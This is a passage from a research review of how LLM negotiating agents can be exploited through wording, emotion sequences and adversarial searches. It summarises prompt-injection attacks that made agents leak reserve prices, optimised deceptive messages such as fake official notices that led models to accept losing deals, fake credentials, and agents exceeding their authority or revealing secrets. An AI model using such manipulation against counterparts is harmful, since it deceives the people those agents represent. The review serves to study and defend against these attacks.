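Zheng and colleagues found that, 74.6% of the time, the scores correctly predicted which side an annotator thought had come out ahead on a turn. This result is for content and manner together, so it doesn't show how much manner adds. The same annotators also supplied both the labels and the verdicts. The scores predicted verdicts better when annotators attributed them to logical arguments than when they attributed them to personal emotion, so even labels that include manner seem to miss part of what sways a listener.

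The scheme would also need a reliable labeller. On the type of commitment, the annotators' agreement with each other was 0.59, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the language models' agreement with people averaged only 0.14. Larger models did better, but models with explicit reasoning did not. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better. One model's output first treated the expert's admission about the rejected testimony as detrimental, then went back and forth over his qualifications and finally labelled it beneficial. A solver using this label would treat the admission as a good move for the witness.

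## Controlled experiments that vary tone and wording

Few experiments on language agents change the wording of a message while keeping the offer fixed. In the closest one, rewriting a product's description raised its sales to AI shoppers by 3 to 6 percentage points on average, but by more than 20 points in some cases. Most other experiments assign an agent a tone and let it choose its own offers, so the results could come from either the tone or the offers.

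### Separating intent, phrasing and chance

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a seller's agent responds to the way a buyer phrases an offer of $150. The researcher could write many versions of the offer, some polite, some blunt and some desperate, and send each one to several fresh copies of the agent, because a language model can give different answers to the same message. Repeating this with offers of $130 and $170 would show how much the price matters compared with the phrasing.

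The buyer's payoff Y then varies for three reasons. If I is the intent (here, the price) and P is the exact phrasing, the total variance is

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | I]) + E[Var(E[Y | P] | I)] + E[Var(Y | P)].

The first term measures how much the average payoff differs between intents, and the second measures how much it differs between phrasings of the same intent. The third is reply noise, the variation among replies to identical text.

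Kunievsky and Evans (2025) use this split in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*. They require a model to give the same distribution of answers to every paraphrase of a request, which is essentially what a sufficient intent set requires of replies. They tested 24 estimation tasks in areas such as personal finance and transport. Each task combined 12 intents, such as different income levels in a tax question, with ten paraphrases, and they asked for 25 replies to each combination. Intent accounted for about 20% of the variance in replies from Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, and about 50% for Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 3 27B. The larger models were also more sensitive to phrasing.

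These tasks weren't negotiations, and the paraphrases were deliberately neutral. Kunievsky and Evans translated each question through several languages and back into English, then discarded versions whose meaning had changed. This suits a test of comprehension, but it would remove the pleas, threats and flattery that an opponent might try. For a test of exploitability, the relevant phrasings are all the messages that the intent labeller maps to the same intent. If the label records only the price, a desperate offer of $150 and a cheerful one are two phrasings of one intent, even though they give the seller different information about the buyer.

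### One good phrasing among fifty

A small average effect can hide one very profitable phrasing. Suppose a buyer has 50 ways to phrase the same low offer, and earns 10 if the seller accepts and nothing otherwise. The seller accepts 49 of the phrasings 40% of the time and the last one 90% of the time. A buyer who picks a phrasing at random earns 4.1 on average, hardly more than the 4 from an ordinary phrasing. Phrasing accounts for only 2% of the variance in payoffs, and randomness in the seller's replies accounts for the other 98%. Phrasing's share is small because it averages over all 50 phrasings, but a buyer can exploit the seller by always using the best one, which earns 9 on average.

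A researcher who tests only some of the phrasings could easily miss that one, just as Gemp and colleagues' search for new tones can miss a profitable instruction. Collecting one reply per phrasing wouldn't identify it either, because about 20 ordinary phrasings would also succeed. Even with 25 replies each, the luckiest ordinary phrasing would probably be accepted about 60% of the time. The researcher would therefore need to retest the most successful phrasings with new replies.

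Too few replies can also make phrasing look more important than it is. In this example, calculating the variance between phrasings from averages of 25 replies would give about three times the true figure, because the averages also differ by chance. Kunievsky and Evans use analysis of variance to deal with this error. *Brittlebench* (2026), which splits scores on benchmark questions in the same way, treats its estimate for prompts as an upper bound. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), chance variation made up 10% to 34% of the variance in outputs.

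### The same first offer in a warm or tough tone

Researchers have run similar experiments with people. *Communicating with Warmth in Distributive Negotiations Is Surprisingly Counterproductive* (Jeong, Minson and colleagues, 2019) reports experiments that kept the first offer constant and made the message either warm and friendly or tough and firm. The two styles differed mainly in length and politeness. In a field experiment, the researchers posed as an iPhone buyer on Craigslist, and the tough messages got larger discounts. In the laboratory, pairs of people bargained over an antique sugar bowl. According to a summary by Jeong's university, HKUST (2022), warm buyers paid 15% more on average.

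Tough wording worked because it drew better counteroffers. An intent such as propose(150) would hide this because it would give the same label to messages that lead to different replies. The people Jeong and colleagues asked to predict the results expected warm messages to do better, so an analyst who listed the useful tones by intuition could leave out the profitable one.

There are two reasons for caution. First, Francesca Gino, who co-wrote the paper, has been accused of data fraud in other work, which she denies. Her three co-authors state on Many Co-Authors, a website that records who collected the data for papers she co-wrote, that she didn't help collect the data for any of these studies. One of the three announced an independent audit in 2023. Second, the advantage of toughness may not be general. *Personality Engineering with AI Agents* (Vaccaro and Curhan, 2026) contrasts it with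 an experiment by Kopelman, Rosette and Thompson, in which displays of positive emotion made deals and concessions more likely. Both experiments compared only a few broad styles.

### Rewriting product descriptions for AI shoppers

The closest test with AI agents involves shopping rather than bargaining. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop and had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Flash choose one of eight products in a category such as staplers or mousepads. They ran 200 trials in each of eight categories, shuffling the product positions each time. A second model, acting for one seller, then rewrote that seller's product description. The researchers gave it the competitors' market shares and told it not to invent features. They then repeated the 200 trials with the same shuffles, prices and ratings, so the new description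 was the only change.

| Shopper | Average change in market share (standard error) | Largest gain reported |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +2.7 points (1.3) | +15.4 points, toilet paper |
| GPT-4.1 | +5.6 points (1.3) | +21.8 points, mousepad |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +4.8 points (1.4) | +23.6 points, iPhone cover |

The new description made no statistically significant difference in three quarters of the 24 combinations of shopper and category. The average gain came largely from the remaining quarter, much as in the example of the 50 phrasings. The largest gains are unlikely to be due to chance, because with 200 trials before and after, chance would rarely move a share by more than about ten percentage points.

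Each product got only one new description, so a seller who tried fifty might have found a better one. The experiment also doesn't separate style from content, because a rewritten description can mention a real feature that the old one left out, and a sensible shopper should respond to that. Comparing several descriptions that list the same features could have separated the two.

*The Language of Bargaining* (2026) tests the effect of paraphrasing in an ultimatum game, where one agent proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or refuses. The researchers repeated the game with two paraphrases of the agents' instructions and a version written in the script of each language. Acceptance rates stayed between 91.9% and 93.3% in English and were lower in Gujarati and Punjabi. The stable English rates suggest that harmless rewording has little effect in that language. But the paraphrases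 changed the researchers' instructions, not the messages between agents, and none of them was an attempt to persuade.

The language of a negotiation can change what happens after similar opening offers. In *Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation* (2026), buyers opened with almost the same offers in English and Korean, but sellers then conceded much more in Korean. Among the 279 negotiations that ended in a deal, the average price was 0.513 in English and 0.263 in Korean on a normalised scale. The paper warns against concluding that Korean gets buyers better prices, because the language also affected which negotiations reached a deal.

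### Feigned desperation in NegotiationArena

*How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi, Chia and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment with assigned tones. It introduced NegotiationArena, software in which two models trade resources, divide $100 or agree on a price. The researchers told one copy of GPT-4, a 2023 model, to fake desperation and beg, while its opponent was GPT-4 without a persona. Pretending to be desperate raised the agent's payoff by about 20%.

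This resembles the plea that persuaded the seller in the invented example, but it doesn't show that the begging itself worked. The instruction told the agent to beg "to get more resources" and left it free to change its offers, so it could have asked for more as well as sounding desperate. Bianchi and colleagues ran 80 games for each pairing in each scenario, all with the same instruction, so the games show how one persona performed but not how much the result depended on particular phrases.

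A second persona, a cunning agent that insulted its opponent, shows why payoffs are more informative than wins. When dividing the $100, it won 82% of the games that didn't end in a tie, whereas an agent without a persona in the same seat never got more than half. But the cunning agent's average payoff was about $49, hardly different from the other agent's, because it got nothing when games ended without a deal, as they sometimes did.

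In another experiment, Bianchi and colleagues inserted proposals of 0 to 10 units into the game and recorded GPT-4's answer to each one 20 times, so they varied the amount instead of the wording. In a standard ultimatum game, GPT-4 accepted almost any offer above zero. When the game had an additional turn before the final decision, it accepted unequal offers less often, although refusing still left it with nothing. GPT-4 sometimes named the ultimatum game in its written reasoning, so it may have memorised the textbook answer. The same method would have tested wording if the proposals had been 20 phrasings of one amount instead of 11 different amounts.

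Bianchi and colleagues also describe a game in which a message outside any sensible list of intents changed the result. GPT-4 offered an even split, and GPT-3.5 replied with an exchange that was impossible under the rules. GPT-4 corrected the mistake twice, but ended up offering most of its money. The researchers suggest that an opponent could make such errors on purpose. A labeller that discarded impossible proposals, or replaced them with the nearest legal one, would hide this strategy from the analysis.

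### Assigned emotions in "Deal Me Maybe"

Luca, Singh and Lepri (2026) ran a much larger experiment for *Deal Me Maybe*. They assigned the buyer and the seller each one of six emotional states, including neutral, giving 36 combinations. The agents bargained over 350 real products, from groceries to real estate, under two budgets and with three repetitions. The models were GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and each bargained only with a copy of itself. The full design has 378,000 negotiations.

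Their software reduces each exchange to a small set of labels. GPT-4o-mini reads the seller's message and extracts a price, then reads the buyer's reply and classifies it as accept, reject or continue. The agents still read the full text, so an emotion can affect their behaviour even though the labels don't record it.

| Buyer's emotion | Deal | Rejection | No decision by the last round | Average discount in completed deals |
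|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.39% | 87.19% | 12.42% | 0.0% |
| Fear | 3.52% | 54.91% | 41.57% | 17.4% |
| Sadness | 6.35% | 59.12% | 34.53% | 10.0% |
| Surprise | 13.09% | 55.73% | 31.18% | 8.0% |
| Neutral | 15.33% | 56.94% | 27.73% | 8.6% |
| Happiness | 28.91% | 30.27% | 40.82% | 10.1% |

With all five models, happy buyers reached a deal far more often than angry ones. Fearful buyers got larger average discounts than happy ones, but these averages include only completed deals, which fearful buyers rarely reached. If a failed negotiation counts as a saving of zero, fearful buyers saved about 0.6% of the retail price per negotiation and happy buyers about 2.9%. The few deals that fearful buyers made could also have been the ones where a discount was easiest to get.

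Several features of the experiment make it hard to attribute these differences to wording. First, each emotion came with behavioral instructions. Angry agents had to respond firmly and resist aggressive discount requests, while fearful agents had to protect their margins and avoid risky concessions. These are bargaining strategies that an intent set could include. The instructions also suit sellers better than buyers, who have no margins to protect.

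Luca and colleagues checked this by removing the instructions and keeping only the emotions. Averaged over the sellers' emotions, angry buyers reached a deal 0.41% of the time and happy buyers 28.9% of the time, almost the same as before. The extra instructions therefore don't explain the deal rates. However, they report only deal rates for this check, so it's unclear whether fearful buyers would still get larger discounts. An agent that receives only the word "anger" may also make different offers as well as write angrier messages.

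Offers could change throughout the experiment, and the buyer made the final decision. The low deal rate of angry buyers mostly reflects their own rejections, which ended 87% of their negotiations, so it doesn't show that sellers disliked their wording. Sellers lowered their prices faster for angry buyers than for any others, by an average of 12.7% of the retail price per round, compared with 4.5% for happy buyers. They could have been responding to the anger or to lower counter-offers. The angry buyers' negotiations were also less than half as long, and if sellers make their largest concessions early, that alone would raise the average per round.

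Assessing exploitability requires knowing how one side's wording changes the other side's decisions. The results for sellers' emotions come closer to showing this, because the buyer decides whether to accept. Surprised sellers reached a deal 18.0% of the time and neutral ones 12.3%. But surprised sellers also gave slightly larger discounts in those deals, 17.5% compared with 16.0%, so the buyers may have responded to the price.

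The deal rates are also low partly because half of the negotiations had no price that both sides could accept. The high budget let the buyer spend 120% of the retail price. The low budget was 80% of the wholesale cost, and the seller was not supposed to accept less than the wholesale cost, so rejection was the correct outcome. If all the deals came from the high-budget half, happy buyers reached a deal in about 58% of the cases where one was possible. The true figure is probably a little lower because some agents broke their limits. A high deal rate therefore does not always indicate good bargaining, and combining the two halves makes it harder to see how much the angry buyers lost by refusing.

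Labelling errors could also affect the results. According to the paper's appendix, the automatic judge agreed with human annotators 72% to 86% of the time on whether a buyer had accepted, rejected or continued. The main text gives almost the same range for agreement about the emotions, so one of the descriptions may be wrong. If the appendix is right, the judge's error rate is many times larger than the angry buyers' deal rate of 0.39%.

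Luca and colleagues could adapt their software to isolate the effect of wording. They could fix the seller's sequence of prices, have a model write each message in several emotional tones, and record how often the buyer accepts at each price. Testing many phrasings of each tone would be better than testing one, because a tone that fails on average can still work in some phrasings.

### Opening prices

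An intent set can represent some weaknesses of language agents because they appear in the offers themselves. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Qwen3-235B-A22B negotiate ten terms of a car sale, including the price, delivery date and warranty. Each agent had private weights for the importance of each term. In 123 negotiations over a sedan, the final price closely followed the first price proposed by either side, but was only weakly related to the weight that the buyer or the seller had on price.

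An opponent could exploit this by opening with an extreme price. If the intents are price proposals, such as propose(150) and propose(100), abstract exploitability would include the gain from doing so, provided the list of prices was long enough. It might not include that gain in the games of Gemp and colleagues where the intents are tones, because the language model chooses the numbers in those games.

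Cosentino and colleagues didn't assign the opening prices at random, so the pattern doesn't prove that the first price caused the last one. Bianchi and colleagues had found a similar correlation of 0.716 between the first and final prices in games between copies of GPT-4. Their sellers' costs varied from 20 to 40, so sellers with higher costs may have had both higher opening prices and higher final prices. The weak relation to the price weights makes such an explanation less likely in the car sales. An experiment with scripted opening prices would show whether they affect the final price.

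The same study found that when the seller learned the buyer's priorities, the buyer's average utility rose from 0.650 to 0.719 and the seller's fell from 0.446 to 0.402. A utility of 1 represents the ideal contract. Sellers tended to give buyers what they wanted without getting anything valuable in return. DeepSeek-R1-671B showed the same pattern, with a gain of 0.070 for the buyer. The agents' instructions stressed the importance of reaching a deal, which may have encouraged these concessions. An intent set that covered all ten terms could represent the concessions, but one that recorded only the price would miss most of them.

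### Bargaining with and without words

Another way to test the effect of language is to remove it and let the players exchange only numbers. Dworkin, Tan and colleagues (2023) compared two groups, one that could talk and one that could only write numeric offers, and found that their average agreed prices were identical. Backus, Blake and colleagues (2023) studied a 2016 change on eBay Germany that let desktop users, but not mobile users, add a message to an offer. Among those who used messages because of the change, bargaining broke down 14% less often. The effect took time to appear, and analysis of the messages suggests that repeat users were learning what to write.

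Words can therefore affect whether people reach a deal even when they don't change the average price. The eBay result suggests that an experiment on first attempts could underestimate what a practised opponent would achieve. But neither comparison measures the effect of phrasing, because players who can write messages can also share information and explain their offers.

The effect of allowing dialogue seems to differ between language models. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), dialogue led GPT-4o-mini to concede more as a buyer, while GPT-4.1-nano kept favouring the seller but softened its position slightly. GPT-4.1-mini rarely adapted unless it had both dialogue and market information. An intent set adequate for one opponent may therefore leave out something important for another.

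### Tone in tests of newer models

More recent benchmarks include stronger models, but tone and offers usually vary together in them. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) compares 13 negotiating agents, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7. Agents that opened with a strong offer and held to it, as both Claude models did, used the language of value and fairness and kept track of their concessions. Agents that accepted easily were warm and gradually moved towards the other side's number, and those that refused easily were terse. In such transcripts, a warm tone would predict poor results even if it had no effect on them, because the warm agents also conceded more.

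*E-Commerce Bench* (2026) has 18 models buy from simulated suppliers with six patterns of behaviour. Average bargaining scores varied by only 0.051 across the patterns, compared with 0.204 across the models. Claude Opus 4.7 bargained best overall and Kimi K2.6 worst. The supplier's behaviour still made a large difference for particular models, and a model's rank could change by as many as 13 places depending on the supplier. The suppliers also differed in how much they conceded, so these results don't isolate the effect of tone.

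Vaccaro and Curhan propose a more systematic approach, in which researchers set an agent's warmth and dominance on numerical scales and vary them in small steps. This would cover far more styles than six named emotions, including combinations that people find hard to sustain, such as high warmth with high dominance. They warn that equal steps on the scale may not produce equal changes in behaviour, and that different models may express the same setting differently. Changing the dominance setting would probably also change what the agent demands, so a test of wording would still have to fix the offers separately.

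## Competitions and adversarial search over whole messages

In the controlled experiments, researchers mostly chose the tones before they knew which would be profitable. Competitions and automated searches keep whatever text earns the most, so they come closer to finding a best response in the full game. In *Profit is the Red Team*, Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026) ran such a search against six language models and got all six to accept deals worse than refusing.

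### The MIT negotiation competition

Michelle Vaccaro, Jared Curhan and colleagues ran a competition in which people wrote prompts for negotiating agents, which then met in a round-robin tournament. MIT Sloan puts the total at more than 180,000 negotiations, and the researchers' analysis of 253 participants uses about 120,000 of those negotiations. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, so no participant had a stronger model.

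GPT-4.5 scored each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance. Some of the scores are hard to interpret. One prompt told the agent to act as a therapist, put rapport above everything else and agree with any criticism. GPT-4.5 gave it 95 for warmth, but also 85 for dominance.

Warm agents reached more deals. When price was the only issue, the researchers' statistical model implies a deal rate of about 55% for a prompt with no warmth and 73% for one with the maximum. When there were several issues, warm agents earned slightly less from each deal. An extra 100 points of warmth was associated with earning 61 fewer points per deal, from a base of about 1,800, while an extra 100 points of dominance was associated with earning 41 more. Warm agents still earned more overall because fewer of their negotiations failed. In the price-only deals, neither trait was clearly related to the value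 an agent claimed.

These correlations may not be causal, because participants chose their own prompts and a person who asks for warmth may also ask for flexibility on price. Together, the two scores explained less than 1% of the variation in points earned.

The entry that claimed the most value used prompt injection. It included text that opposing agents treated as instructions, which led them to reveal their bargaining positions. The entry ranked in the bottom 4th percentile for counterpart satisfaction, which hurt its overall ranking because the competition scored satisfaction as well as value. Exploitability depends only on payoffs, so this entry was the most informative for measuring it. Scoring satisfaction also gave participants a reason not to look for such text, and a contest scored only on payoffs might have produced more of it.

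### A message without a label

Suppose a seller will accept any price of $200 or more and a buyer will pay up to $300. The possible intents are proposing a price, accepting, rejecting and asking a question. With ordinary messages, the two agents settle on $250, and no other choice of intents would earn the buyer more. The buyer's measured gain from deviating is therefore 0.

Suppose the buyer can write a message that makes the seller's agent reveal its minimum. The buyer then offers $205, the seller accepts, and the buyer has gained $45 by deviating. The labeller has to give this message the closest available label, which is probably "ask a question". But when the solver tries that intent, the generator writes something like "How old is it?", which doesn't make the agent reveal its minimum. The abstract game therefore contains no move with the effect of the real message, and the exploitability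 score stays at 0.

The labeller might also read the seller's answer, "my minimum is $200", as a proposal of $200, which would make a leak look like an ordinary concession. An analyst could add labels for instructions and leaks, but would have to know about the attack first. The generator would also have to write an attack message that works, and most attempts might fail.

### Fixed concessions with different wording

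We can't tell from the competition how much the injected text contributed, because the winning agent also chose its own offers. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, separates the effect of the text from that of the offers. An agent negotiates a refund, a bill or a sale for a person against a program that makes concessions by a fixed rule. Four of the program's tactics change only what it writes. Liu tested 17 open-weight models and counted an episode as a faithful success if the agent reached the right outcome without accepting terms below the person's limit, exceeding its authority or revealing a secret.

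| Counterpart's wording | Change in episodes with a breach | Change in faithful success |
|---|---|---|
| Injected instruction | +16 points | −12 points |
| Pretext for requesting private information | +4 points | −3 points |
| False urgency | +1 point | 0 points |
| False claim of authority | 0 points | +1 point |

Injected instructions lowered faithful success in all 17 models. The models followed them in 5% to 57% of the episodes in which they appeared. The other effects were small, and those of urgency and authority could easily be due to chance. These tests used prepared templates, so they are weak evidence of what an opponent could achieve by trying many versions of a message.

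Liu also measured how much surplus an agent loses by leaking information. A simple rule-based agent earned 70% of the surplus available to a faithful negotiator, but nothing when it added a sentence stating the person's limit. This result is guaranteed because the counterpart follows a rule of offering exactly the limit and then conceding nothing more. Liu notes that real language models often fail to take advantage of such information, but the result is still relevant to exploitability, which assumes an opponent who uses it.

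### EvoEmo's search over sequences of emotions

Gemp and colleagues' version of PSRO looked for a single new tone to keep throughout a conversation. Long, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *EvoEmo*, searched for ways of changing emotion from turn to turn. Their buyer can be angry, disgusted, afraid, happy, sad, surprised or neutral. Its strategy is mainly a seven-by-seven table P, where

Pᵢⱼ = the probability that the next emotion is j when the current one is i.

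Each row sums to 1, so the table has 42 free parameters. Two more control how random the choices are. On each turn, the software draws an emotion from the table and tells the language model that it feels that emotion. The model then writes the message and chooses the offer.

An evolutionary algorithm improves these strategies over five generations of 20. It runs negotiations with each one, favours those that earn more, combines parts of their emotion sequences and makes random changes. A strategy's reward is zero without a deal and otherwise proportional to

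b / (1 + log e),

where b is the buyer's savings and e the number of rounds. The formula rewards speed as well as price. For example, it prefers savings of 40% in six rounds to savings of 45% in ten, so the search might discard the strategy that gets the best price.

Long and colleagues used 20 scenarios from He and colleagues' Craigslist data, with GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 as buyers and sellers in all nine pairings. The sellers and the neutral buyers got no emotional instructions. In every pairing, the evolved buyers saved more on average than both the neutral buyers and buyers with one fixed emotion. The paper plots these averages with 95% confidence intervals but gives numbers only for its side experiments. In one of those, savings rose from 11.4% after one generation to 41.7% after five, then levelled off at 40.1% after ten. It is unclear what these percentages measure,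 because the paper defines savings once as a share of the asking price and once as a share of the gap between the asking price and the seller's cost.

The algorithm tested its strategies against the same sellers it had trained on. This suits a test of exploitability, since a best response is by definition fitted to one opponent, but it would be a flaw in a test of general negotiating skill.

Among the sellers, GPT-5-mini conceded more to anger and disgust, while DeepSeek-V3.1 conceded more to sadness and fear. Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly responded to any fixed negative emotion but conceded more to the evolved emotion sequences. An analyst who had tried only fixed emotions would have concluded that Gemini couldn't be exploited through emotion.

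The same could be true of EvoEmo's own search. Seven emotions allow 16,807 sequences over five turns, but each sequence specifies only emotions. If the search had failed against Gemini, a false claim or an injected instruction might still have worked. A successful search does reveal a weakness, but not necessarily to wording, because the buyer's offers could change too.

The emotion labels also leave out much of what the buyers wrote. In a sample negotiation over a $120 chandelier, a tearful buyer says it will have to skip meals and borrow from a friend, and gets the price down to $100. The label "sad" describes the buyer's tone but not the invented hardship. The sellers also applied pressure, including by inventing deadlines. Long and colleagues say the sellers learned this through EvoEmo, but only the buyers evolved, so the sellers' tactics more likely came from the underlying models and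 their prompts.

### Searching for profit without a list

Wang and colleagues dropped the list. Their attacker is a copy of GPT-5.2 prompted with instructions on how to play. The search generates variations of the prompt, plays several games with each, keeps the most profitable and repeats. It uses no categories of attack and no judge of what counts as manipulation.

In their bargaining game, two players divide 100 units, and each has a private cost of 30. A deal therefore creates a surplus of 40, while refusal leaves both with 0. If the attacker earns more than 40 from a deal, the target has accepted less than its cost. The table shows the average surplus over 20 games before and after the search. The last column shows the target's surplus after the researchers added defensive rules to its prompt.

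| Target | Attacker before search | Attacker after search | Target after search | Target with added rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.50 | 65.00 | −25.00 | 7.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.00 | 64.45 | −24.45 | 5.00 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.50 | 57.85 | −17.85 | 1.55 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.00 | 55.25 | −15.25 | 4.10 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.25 | 42.40 | −2.40 | 5.70 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.25 | 39.10 | −13.10 | 9.30 |

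GPT-5.2 refused more often than the other targets, but when it did agree to a deal, it lost nearly as much as the worst of them. The two sides' average surpluses add up to 26 instead of 40, which means that only 13 of the 20 games ended in a deal. In those 13, the attacker averaged about 60 and GPT-5.2 about −20. The attacker's surplus alone makes GPT-5.2 seem the hardest to exploit because that average includes the games without a deal.

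The paper describes most of the successful tactics as ordinary negotiation, such as urgency and plausible constraints. Its examples also include false statements about the rules or scoring, and messages disguised as official notices. False urgency and false authority had almost no effect in Liu's templates. The models and games differed, so the comparison is loose, but it fits the idea that a tactic can fail on average and still work in an optimised version.

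The attacker could change both its offers and its words, and Wang and colleagues didn't repeat the attacks with the same offers and no text. Still, a target that considered only the numbers would have refused every deal that left it below zero, so an abstract game with such a target would have shown none of these losses. The results are lower bounds, so Kimi-K2's smaller loss could mean that it is more robust or that the search against it was less successful.

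The same pattern appeared in an auction, a trade between a buyer and a seller, and a game about funding a shared project. In the auction, both bidders valued the item at 30, and the optimised attacker sometimes won while paying less than 5.

### Fake credentials and injected text in a marketplace

An agent that shops in a marketplace reads text from many sellers, any of whom can try to manipulate it. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulates a market in which assistant agents look for restaurants or building contractors, talk to the businesses' agents and pay for an order. The researchers added manipulative text to a business's description and counted how many of three possible payments the business received. The text contained fake credentials, invented reviews, frightening claims about competitors or one of two kinds of injected instruction.

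The results depended heavily on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted, although Gemini was somewhat vulnerable to the stronger injection in the restaurant market. With GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, injected text often diverted all payments to the manipulative business. Fake credentials and reviews also worked on the two smaller models. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

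Some of these failures don't concern wording. A real award is a sensible reason to choose a restaurant, and the agents may have had no way to check whether an award was fake. An intent such as "claim an award" could represent this tactic, but an intent set limited to menus and prices would omit it.

Every model also strongly favoured the first proposal it received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time. A business could exploit this by answering quickly, without changing its message. An abstract game in which all proposals arrive together would leave out this advantage, even if its intents described the messages perfectly.

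### How much depends on the target

Ordinary opponents don't search for a winning message, and the outcome can then depend far more on which agent they message than on the wording. *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,049 games among 15 agents, in which one agent asks for money and the other holds $100 that it should try to keep. The identity of the holder explained 47% of the variance in the amount given, compared with 2% for the identity of the requester. Without the most extreme agents, the figures were 22% and 4%.

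The researchers also varied whether the appeal was for one person or for a group. This changed what the requesters wrote, but they raised 19.8% of the money when appealing for one person and 22.0% when appealing for a group, and a statistical test ruled out anything more than a small difference. Intents that recorded only requests and amounts would therefore lose little by merging the two appeals. Those intents would also be enough to identify the weakest holders, who gave money to almost anybody.

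These results don't extend to the messages that an optimised attacker would send. The rules barred requesters from using threats or deception, and nobody selected the requests that earned the most. As in the example of the 50 phrasings, a share of 2% doesn't rule out a rare message that works on an otherwise stubborn holder.

### Defences

Wang and colleagues drew their added rules from the targets' own failures. They showed each target the games in which it had done worst, had it summarise its mistakes in short notes, and put the notes at the start of its prompt. Every target then earned a positive surplus against the same attacker, but only between 1.55 and 9.30, while an even split would have given them 20.

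An attacker can also search again against the new rules. Wang and colleagues report preliminary evidence that the improved targets resisted new searches in most settings, though a minority needed further rounds of defence. They give no figures, so how exploitable the targets remain is unknown.

Liu tried three defences on one model, Qwen3.5-9B, and none raised faithful success. A checklist of duties made no significant difference. A more elaborate set of instructions reduced breaches but also cut the share of negotiations that ended in a deal from 59% to 26%, and faithful success fell by 7 points. The third defence, a program, blocked nearly all unauthorised agreements, but it couldn't stop the agent from revealing secrets because it didn't read messages.

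Training can have much larger effects, in either direction. When Sadab and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 8,000 persuasive dialogues, which contained almost no refusals, it went from giving away 12% of its money to giving away 84%. They also trained a small model to imitate two holders that never lost, and its losses fell from 95% to 1%. Even against a requester trained to extract more money, it gave away only 2.1%. However, defence is unusually easy in this game because a holder loses nothing by refusing every request, whereas a buyer or seller who did the same would never make a deal.

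A more drastic defence is to remove the messages. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply-chain contracts, compares agents that can talk with agents that exchange only structured offers. Removing the language hardly changed the buyers' average share of the surplus, but the effect varied by model. The surplus shifted towards buyers with some OpenAI models and towards sellers with some Gemini models, while five other models showed no detectable change.

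If the rules allow only offers from a fixed list, and the analyst uses the same list, the abstract game includes every allowed message. Abstract and full exploitability are then equal, provided that the payoffs and the model of the agent are also right. Restricting messages this way may lead to fewer agreements, as Backus and colleagues' eBay study suggests.
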